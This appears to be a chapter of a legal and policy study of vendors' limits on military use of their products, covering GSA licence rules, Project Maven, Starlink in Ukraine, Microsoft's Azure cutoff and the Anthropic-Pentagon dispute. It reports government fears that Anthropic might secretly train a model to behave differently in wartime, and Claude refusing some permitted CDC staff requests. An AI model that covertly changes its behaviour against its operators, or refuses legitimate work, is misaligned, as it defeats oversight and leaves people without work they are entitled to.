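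The General Services Administration (GSA) has a longer list. GSA buys for much of the civilian government, and the military can also use its contracts. The table draws on GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018), which was still in force in June 2026, and on its wider version of the rule on indemnities, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018).

| Term in the vendor's licence | What applies instead |
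|---|---|
| State or foreign law governs the agreement | Federal law, in almost all cases |
| The vendor chooses where to settle disputes | The forum that federal law prescribes |
| Disputes go to binding arbitration | No binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorises it |
| The vendor may suspend the customer during a dispute | The vendor keeps performing, except as the contract allows |
| The vendor may change the terms whenever it likes | Material changes need the government's agreement |
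| The licence renews automatically | An authorised official must agree to renew it |
| The vendor may audit the customer and charge for breaches | The vendor pays for the audit, and the government owes nothing while it disputes the charge |
| The customer covers the vendor's losses, penalties or legal costs | The government does not owe unauthorised costs of this kind |

The clause's list of objectionable terms does not include limits on what the government may use the software for. When GSA adopted the clause, it explained that officials would need to negotiate only if a licence contained objectionable terms not on the list. An official who objects to a ban on weapons design must therefore negotiate over it.

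The list does make such a ban harder to enforce. Suppose an agency signs a three-year contract for an AI service whose usage policy forbids tracking individuals, but uses it to track people anyway. Unless the contract allows the vendor to suspend service, the vendor must keep the service running while it pursues a legal claim. It usually cannot get an injunction. The vendor also cannot add a ban on weapons design in the second year by posting a new policy on its website, because that would be a material change.

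This is close to the position of a patent owner under section 1498, who can ask for money but cannot stop the government. Money may be of little use to a vendor that objects to surveillance on moral grounds, since the tracking may not have cost it anything. A built-in filter would help the vendor more, because if the filter had blocked tracking from the start, the vendor could argue that it was not suspending any right it had granted.

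### Limits on purpose in real products

Some familiar limits resemble safety conditions. Sun Microsystems' standard licence for Java, a widely used programming platform, stated for years that the software was not designed or intended for use in nuclear facilities. Google's standard cloud terms have gone further and barred customers from using the service for "high risk activities", such as weaponry. Google also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but large customers can negotiate different terms, so the Pentagon may not have accepted that ban.

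AI contracts provide more direct evidence. Michael said he inherited terms that stopped the department from using Anthropic's model to plan missile or bomb strikes. If his account is right, the department had accepted a contractor's limit on a central military task, at least until he tried to change it.

According to Washington Technology, the published part of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but ties this ban to existing legal authorities.

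### Five ways to buy the same model

Tillipman describes five common purchasing routes. Suppose a naval engineering office wants an AI model to help design a warhead, and the vendor's usage policy forbids weapons design.

If the office makes an ordinary commercial purchase, the ban applies unless the vendor agrees to an exception.

The office may already have access to a model through its productivity software, since Microsoft and Google sell AI features as additions to larger agreements. To change the term on weapons design, the office would then have to renegotiate the agreement that also covers its other software. Tillipman writes that in practice the vendor's usual terms tend to prevail.

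The office could also order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide set of contracts. The terms GSA had already negotiated would apply, and the office generally could not override a usage policy that GSA had accepted. The defence department's own rule on commercial licences does not cover these orders. GSA has drafted an AI clause that includes a licence for any lawful purpose and, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, would override conflicting vendor terms. The proposal is some evidence that usage policies now have force under the schedule, since GSA would otherwise have less reason to make it.

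A negotiated contract under Part 15 of the federal rules gives the office more influence. The office can make weapons design a requirement and reject any offer that excludes it. But these purchases take longer, and the defence department's leaders have told officials to favour quick commercial methods, under which vendors' terms are hardest to change.

An other transaction agreement has no default terms on use. If the Navy insists on the right to design weapons and the vendor insists on banning it, there is no deal. The Pentagon used these agreements in 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The rule on commercial licences did not dictate what they allowed, so it is stronger evidence about how the military usually buys software than about what Anthropic was entitled to under its agreement.

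### Tillipman's argument and the reply

Tillipman argues that people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute treated an ordinary feature of procurement as something new. She rejects the idea that a contractor "categorically cannot restrict government use of its products".

The trade associations make a similar case in their brief for Anthropic. Many of their members sell to the department on commercial terms, "much as Anthropic has", and the associations argue that nothing in procurement law lets officials treat a dispute over such terms as a security risk. They quote President Trump's complaint that Anthropic was trying to make the department obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", but they regard terms of service as an ordinary arrangement that vendors and agencies have used for decades. The associations were on the losing side of that case, and they represent software firms,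 which benefit from selling one product on one set of terms.

Other lawyers put more weight on the government's power to set its own terms. The law firm Bradley (2026) warns technology companies that "Federal contracts do not work like commercial software licenses". According to a Lawfare article on the draft GSA clause, the government does not have to accept commercial terms, but special requirements may force vendors to build separate systems and get new commitments from their suppliers. The government then has to decide whether the change is worth the price.

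Defence officials can also reply that office software is not a weapon. No army has to change its plans because a spreadsheet licence forbids using the software to run a nuclear reactor. Officials may have accepted such terms for thirty years because they never wanted to do what the terms forbade, in which case their acceptance is poor evidence that they agreed to let vendors limit combat operations. A ban on planning strikes matters far more to an army, and Congress was almost certainly not thinking of AI models when it told agencies in 1994 to buy ready-made products.

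This reply is a persuasive account of why vendors' limits caused so little trouble before AI, but it does not show that the licensing rule stops applying when software becomes important in combat. The definition of commercial software has no exception for combat, and the department has a separate policy for buying major weapon systems as commercial products. The Air Force bought the C-130J transport as a commercial product.

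The importance of a use matters more under the exception for users' needs. An official who needs software to plan air strikes has a much better reason to reject a licence that forbids such planning than one who only needs it to write letters. The first official can refuse to buy the software but cannot make the vendor sell it on other terms.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". She is at least as worried about what the government fails to obtain when it buys on commercial terms, including rights to audit AI systems and protection against dependence on one vendor. She argues that a firm that fears punishment for bargaining hard will accept poor terms without objecting, even when they are also bad for the government.

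## Project Maven, Starlink and Azure: firms that withdrew or withheld a service

When the US government breaks a vendor's licence terms, the vendor can usually claim only money. Firms have had more effect on armed forces by withdrawing or limiting their services. Google let a Pentagon contract run out, SpaceX limited what Ukraine's forces could do with its satellite internet service, and Microsoft switched off cloud services for a unit of the Israeli military.

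### Google and the drone footage

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI, because drones record more video than analysts can watch. Google's software labelled objects in the footage, such as cars and people. According to 9to5Google, Google supplied open-source software that its cloud customers could already get, and said the system would only handle unclassified data and flag images for people to check. Global News reported that Google also insisted the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

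Labels like these can help an analyst count lorries at a depot, but also help pick a target for a drone strike. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by 4 April 2018. The number later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*.

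The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks "once it's delivered" (reprinted in Trope). They agreed with the defence officials who say that the user decides how to use a system after delivery, and concluded that Google should not deliver the software at all.

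Google finished the Maven contract but told staff in June 2018 that it would not seek another when that one expired in 2019. That month it also published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons. Pichai said the company would still work with the military "in many other areas". Over the next three years, Trope writes, Google won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships and to support aircraft maintenance for the Air Force. Other firms, most prominently Palantir, continued the Maven work.

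Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Two of its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that by May 2026 the company had a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and that the employees who objected appeared to have little leverage. Google could drop the pledge without anyone's agreement because it had never been a term of a contract with the Pentagon.

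### The duty to keep working

Google may not have been free to leave Maven earlier than it did. The contract is not public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel it, especially not because its employees objected.

A federal statute lets agencies require a contractor to keep working during a dispute. Under the standard disputes clause, the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance of this contract" until the dispute is resolved, and must meanwhile obey the contracting officer's decision. That officer manages the contract for the government, so one side of the dispute makes the first ruling on it. Trope notes that private customers seldom get such a promise from their suppliers. The government has reason to want one, since a quarrel over an invoice could otherwise leave a base without fuel.

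Suppose a firm labels drone footage for the Air Force under a two-year contract that forbids using the labels to choose targets. Six months in, it learns that a squadron is doing that. The firm files a claim, and the contracting officer decides that the squadron's work does not count as choosing targets. The firm appeals, which takes 20 months. If the disputes clause covers the claim, the firm has to keep labelling footage, including the squadron's, for the remaining 18 months of the contract. If it stops, the government can end the contract for default and charge the firm the extra cost of a replacement. If it continues and wins the appeal, the squadron will already have used the labels.

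The firm's lawyers would look closely at the clause's wording. The basic version covers claims "arising under" the contract, which may exclude a claim that the government has broken it. When agencies need the work to continue, they can use a broader version that also covers claims "relating to" the contract.

Even a firm with a good legal argument for withdrawing a service has a commercial reason to keep providing it. Officials record how well each contractor performs and consult those records when they award new contracts, so a firm that withdraws may lose work unrelated to the dispute.

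But the duty ends with the contract, so Google could decline a new one without proving that the Pentagon had done anything wrong. Because the duty comes from US federal contracts, it also did not apply to SpaceX when the firm was supplying Ukraine without a military contract, or to Microsoft's dealings with Israel.

### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Users connect to the satellites through a terminal about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX activated the service in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of February 2022, at the request of a Ukrainian minister, and supplied the first terminals itself. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it to talk to one another, fly drones and aim artillery. SpaceX can remotely turn the service off over a particular area.

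In a March 2026 post quoted by EurAsian Times, Musk said that Starlink's commercial terms forbid using a terminal for "weapon systems" and that SpaceX shuts down such use when it discovers it. At other times he has said the commercial service is for civilian or defensive purposes. These are different rules, because a drone that flies into an incoming attack drone is a weapon with a defensive purpose.

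Musk does not dispute that in September 2022 he refused Ukraine's request for Starlink support for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol in Crimea. He feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Fortune (2023) reported that he had no military contract at the time and was providing terminals for free. Walter Isaacson's biography originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage there and that he had refused to add it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

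SpaceX has also openly restricted the use of Starlink with drones. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes". She said there were things SpaceX could do to prevent it, "and have done", but did not say what they were.

The reported shutdown around Kherson is more serious but less certain. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that, on or around 30 September 2022, Musk had a senior engineer cut Starlink coverage in several areas Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which carried the Reuters investigation. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that drones watching Russian troops went dark and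 that an attempt to surround the Russians at Beryslav failed. Ukraine later recaptured the town.

SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" without identifying an error. Musk had written a few months earlier, in March 2025, that "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or how long the outage lasted. Four people described losing their connection, and some news outlets had reported an outage in 2022, so the evidence that the service failed is stronger than the evidence that Musk caused it.

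If the report is right, the shutdown did more damage than the refusal over Crimea, because the soldiers near Beryslav had already gone into battle when they lost their connection. An officer planning the Sevastopol raid could have learned beforehand that the boats would have no connection.

### When the Pentagon paid for the service

In June 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine. Palerm's *SpaceX pentagon contract for Ukraine* quotes a statement in which the Pentagon declined to give the price, scope or timetable for security reasons. A December 2024 contract moved 2,500 terminals onto Starshield, the military version, where 500 were already connected. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) describes Starshield as a classified, encrypted signal carried over Starlink.

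These contracts should have made it harder for SpaceX to withhold service, because it now owed that service to the US government. They gave Ukraine less protection, because Washington had bought the service and could restrict it too. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Ukraine was seeking President Trump's help to get permission to use Starlink against targets inside Russia.

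On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when they moved fast, and nobody had warned the troops. Some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, and at least one unit cancelled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Crews could fly more slowly to keep the signal, but that made the drones easier to shoot down. An adviser to President Zelensky said the limit also threatened the interceptors Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones.

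Service improved within two days, and by 24 October Ukraine said it had regained full use, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*.

Who imposed the limit is still in dispute. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military and "ultimately POTUS" decide any limits. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters the order came from inside the White House, and that one senior official said it did not come from the president. Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order after discussing it with Trump. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to its *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX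 satellite network, sources say* also cites sources who attributed the decision to Musk.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone in the White House had ordered a slowdown. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." But SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the decision came from the White House, according to a CNN report cited in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026).

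Part of the confusion may come from the name Starshield. In a letter to Musk, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, distinguished the service in Ukraine from satellite systems that SpaceX is developing for the government to own. The service in Ukraine runs on SpaceX's commercial satellites under a government contract. If that is right, the government has a legal claim to the service, but SpaceX runs the satellites and may be able to change the service without asking. Himes wrote that using commercial satellites "in no way" entitled SpaceX to make such changes, and he threatened to withhold his support for funding the government-owned systems.

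Whether the White House ordered the Starlink restriction or Musk acted alone matters for the principle that the military decides how to use what it buys. If the White House ordered it, SpaceX was doing what its customer wanted, and Ukraine was in much the same position as a foreign air force that depends on Washington for its F-35s. If Musk acted alone, a contractor restricted a wartime service that the US government had paid for, and the contract did not prevent it.

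In November Zelensky reported new speed limits along the front and over Russian-occupied land, but SpaceX denied making any changes. The two sides still disagreed on 2 December, when Musk said he had restricted only commercial Starlink and Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

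Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). But this term had not stopped the unit, and Microsoft had trouble finding out whether anyone was breaking it. The company had promised not to look at its customers' content, so its reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and emails. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

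Microsoft avoided prying into military secrets by relying on its own records and press reports, but it would presumably have missed a better-kept secret. A cloud provider can monitor its customers only if its promises to them allow it.

The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith said this supported "elements of" the newspaper's reporting. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) went further, reporting that the review had determined the products were helping with mass surveillance. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It discussed the decision with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

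Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government.

The unit had apparently moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, long before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft could stop the unit from using Azure but not from continuing the surveillance elsewhere.

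### Harm, notice and substitutes

The table treats the reported shutdown near Kherson separately from the Starshield limits of October 2026, because the evidence and the contracts were different.

| Case | Whom the interruption harmed | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | No soldiers, as far as is known | Months, until the contract ended | Other AI firms |
| Starlink near Kherson, as Reuters reported it | Ukrainian troops in the middle of an offensive | None | None ready at the front |
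| Starshield, October 2026 | Drone crews, and perhaps people whom interceptors would have protected | None | Few for fast-moving drones |
| Azure | The intelligence unit, probably not much | Seven weeks after the press report | Another cloud service |

The harm depended more on how much warning the military had and whether it could find a replacement than on the firm's motive. Musk's reported fear of nuclear war was at least as serious a reason for stopping as the Google employees' objection to military work. But Google gave the Pentagon time to find another supplier, while soldiers who lose their connection in battle cannot look for another provider. The Starlink case in Ukraine therefore supports officials' worries about interrupted operations much better than Project Maven does.

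A ban on cutting off service mid-operation would address much of this worry, and a contractor could accept it without agreeing to every future use. Before withdrawing, the contractor would have to give notice and keep providing the service for, say, six months. Even six months might be too short for a service such as Starlink, because a rival would need its own satellites.

The Pentagon learned from Maven that it could replace an AI supplier. The head of its Defense Innovation Unit, which recruits technology firms, called Google's departure regrettable but said that 60 companies had applied for a recent AI project. But by 2026, officials feared that Anthropic might cut off their access.

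The episode showed Unit 8200 that a cloud provider may act on press reports even if it never reads its customers' files. The unit limited the damage by moving its data early.

Ukraine learned that having an ally pay for a service did not guarantee access to it. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that by December 2026 Ukraine was finding ways around Musk's limits on Starlink, and NATO countries wanted their own satellite systems.

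The United States also depends on SpaceX. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to consider whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the government needed "contractual assurances" that he would not cut it off. The Pentagon has since argued with SpaceX over prices during the war with Iran. It was still considering more than 3,500 additional Starshield subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*.

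## Anthropic and the Pentagon, July 2025 to March 2026: two restrictions and the "any lawful use" clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for the department. It was an other transaction agreement for prototypes, according to Tillipman, so the two sides had to negotiate most of its terms. Anthropic ruled out two uses of its model, Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a firm or product endangers government systems. Officials can use this finding to exclude the firm or product from contracts.

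### Restrictions that the department accepted

Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024 when the agreement was made, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that would, for example, analyse Top Secret documents.

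Palantir and the other firms that supplied Claude to the department had agreed to a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the looser policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court took much of this history from statements by Anthropic's executives that the government did not dispute. It ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026, a month before the appeals court ruled for the government on a parallel designation.

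While these restrictions applied, the department's security officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for Top Secret work. Emil Michael, who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials who signed the first deals had been "asleep at the wheel". That may explain the 2024 deals, but the $200 million agreement came six months into President Trump's second term. Anthropic says its contracts with the department never included the two uses.

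On Claude Gov, the usage policy was only a contract term. Anthropic could not see what military users typed or block a request. The system scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and they had no effect on the model's answers. If an office had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from Palantir or the press.

### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

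In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million civilian and military staff. The department insisted for the first time on "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

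Michael tested the ban on autonomous weapons with hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and only an AI-controlled laser can shoot them down in time. He says Anthropic granted an exception for this. In another, the military has 90 seconds to respond to approaching hypersonic missiles. By his account, Anthropic's negotiators said this might be an exception too, but that he should call them each time he needed one.

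Anthropic has called this account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described the two sides' accounts as "starkly different". Michael later told the court that the exchange was on 4 December 2025. Anthropic told the court that it had proposed contract language expressly giving up any authority over how the government conducts its missions.

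If Michael's account is right, his objection is strong, since a commander with 90 seconds to act can't phone a supplier. But a contract could list missile defence as a permitted use. Michael says Anthropic also agreed with him that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would need automation because no human could react in time.

Michael complained more broadly that he could not anticipate every exception for a department of that size. He also rejected a compromise based on a weapon's purpose, telling Amodei in an email that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes the email and his description of Anthropic's guardrails as "just not workable".

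The two sides agreed about some of the hardest examples but disagreed about who would decide a case that nobody had foreseen. An "any lawful use" clause would let the department go ahead unless the law forbade it, while Anthropic's terms would require the company's consent if the case fell within one of the two bans and the contract listed no exception.

### What Hegseth ordered in January

Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general policy on 9 January 2026. In his AI strategy memorandum, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts. He set no deadline for his separate instruction to use models free from usage policy constraints.

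The clause alone might not give the military what it wanted. Suppose the Air Force signs a contract that permits any lawful use, and a planner asks the model which bridges to bomb to delay an enemy advance. If the maker has trained the model to refuse requests for help with violence, the planner gets no answer, even though the contract permits the request. The Air Force could complain to the maker, or even sue, but it would still need a model that doesn't refuse. Hegseth's instruction about models addresses this problem.

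Something similar had happened in 2025 at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other firms to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly, but the court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Tillipman thinks Hegseth meant "usage policy constraints" to cover restrictions built into a model as well as contract terms. The phrase could refer only to contract terms, since a usage policy is a document, but her reading is more persuasive. If he meant only contract terms, the instruction about models would add little to the clause. He also put that instruction directly after a ban on models with ideological "tuning", which concerns how a firm trains its model. Tillipman points to similar wording in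 the GSA's draft clause for civilian agencies, which would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

### The question to Palantir

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that involved air strikes and Palantir's software, which uses Claude. Michael said a senior Anthropic executive afterwards asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. A Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the question, and Michael called this the real "trigger point" in the talks.

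Michael had two complaints. He thought Anthropic was trying to obtain classified information, and that it was hinting it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved of an operation. He told Pirate Wires that this would mean "putting real lives at risk".

Anthropic called this account false too, and said it had discussed only "strictly technical matters" with its partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the law or the ethics of the raid. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told it, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid. Michael later wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" that use. The restrictions therefore did not hinder the raid, and Michael's concern was about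 later operations.

Anthropic probably could not have stopped one of those operations while it was under way, in the way Musk is said to have cut off troops in battle near Kherson. The company gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it on its own systems. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the department and its cloud suppliers would test it before use.

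But Anthropic could have stopped supplying new models, or trained the next one to behave differently. The government's lawyers later argued that it might secretly train a model this way. Testing reduces this risk but does not remove it, for much the same reason that a European air force cannot rule out a hidden switch in an F-35.

Officials may also have believed in February that Anthropic could see more of the military's work than it actually could. One person told Axios that the company could see enough to be confident that users were following its policies. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic later told the court.

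### Weapons that choose their own targets

Anthropic's clearest account of the two excluded uses is *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defence of democracy.

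His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable. He also thought the weapons needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", because they could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to help the department make the technology more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

A very low error rate can still be a problem when the military uses a weapon on a large scale. Suppose an air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile once in every million objects it assesses. One battery that assesses 100 objects a day would make this mistake about once every 27 years, but a thousand such batteries would make it about once every ten days. A person who checked each target might catch the error, but might also be too slow to stop a real missile.

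The department wanted to weigh these risks itself. Its officials already decide whether to accept the danger from a faulty hatch or an overloaded transport plane, and Michael said the military had plenty of its own restrictions and safety tests. In his January memorandum, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

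Amodei tried to present Anthropic's position as expert advice. He wrote to Michael on 15 January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and that it was not second-guessing how the department conducted operations. An aircraft manufacturer can give the same reason for a maximum takeoff weight, but the department can overrule that advice. Anthropic wanted its limit to bind the department until both sides agreed to change it.

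### Surveillance that may be legal

The other restriction covered "mass domestic surveillance". Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence work, but said the law had not caught up with what AI could do to Americans' privacy. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little on its own, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

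Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million American phones. An analyst who spends an hour on each phone, working out where its owner lives, prays and attends political meetings, would need about 500 years of full-time work, while an AI model might finish in days. If the purchase and the analysis were both lawful, an "any lawful use" clause would permit the model to do the analysis, but Anthropic's restriction would not.

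Anthropic also told the court that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and so break the law by accident. Better models could solve this technical problem, but they would strengthen Amodei's main objection, because they would also be better at tracking people. This restriction was therefore much less like a safety condition than the one on autonomous weapons.

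Michael found the objection hypocritical. He said that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet "at mass scale", yet Anthropic was telling him that he could not. He also said that mass surveillance was not the department's business, since "we're not the FBI". His charge is partly fair, but a company that collects text to train a model lacks the government's power to investigate or arrest the people who wrote it.

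If the department had no plans for mass surveillance, the restriction would have had little practical effect, but officials still had reasons to refuse it. They thought it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses. They were also negotiating with three of Anthropic's rivals, and one person told Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

Michael also called the two issues "red herrings" and thought Anthropic was leaking them to the press to win customers and recruit researchers. His own position has drawn scrutiny because financial disclosures cited by The Next Web show that he held stock in xAI, which, according to a source who spoke to Axios, had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification.

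### The ultimatum and the last offers

By mid-February the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off. Claude was then the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in Washington. The government has not disputed Heck's account. She says Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told them that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

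He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind many of the government's Agent Orange contracts, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The threats are easier to reconcile if officials feared depending on a supplier they didn't trust. But if the department had truly expected sabotage, it would have had little reason to force Anthropic to supply more software.

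The Pentagon then made what it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The day before the deadline, Amodei emailed Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said further proposals also "did not concede in any meaningful way".

The gap may have been narrower than that suggests. According to Coinlive, Amodei told staff in an internal memo that near the end of the talks the department had proposed deleting a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. The clause would have covered cases like the purchased phone records. Amodei wrote the memo in the hours after the talks broke down, and later apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

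Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose another supplier. He said Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting operations. Shortly before, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026).

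At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also said that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

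### A designated risk still in use

After the announcement, the department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable its model or change how the model behaved during a war. He said the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He added that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during military operations.

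Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes. It was much narrower than his announcement. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied to customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day. Michael may have seen the designation as a way to get a better deal, which is a different purpose from keeping a saboteur out of military systems.

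The military kept using Claude. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to continue service for up to six months, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Meanwhile, Claude was proposing targets for the American campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman. The Post also reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

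Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon with Anthropic's models at a nominal price, with help from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

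## The Anthropic lawsuits: can a restriction on use make a contractor a security risk?

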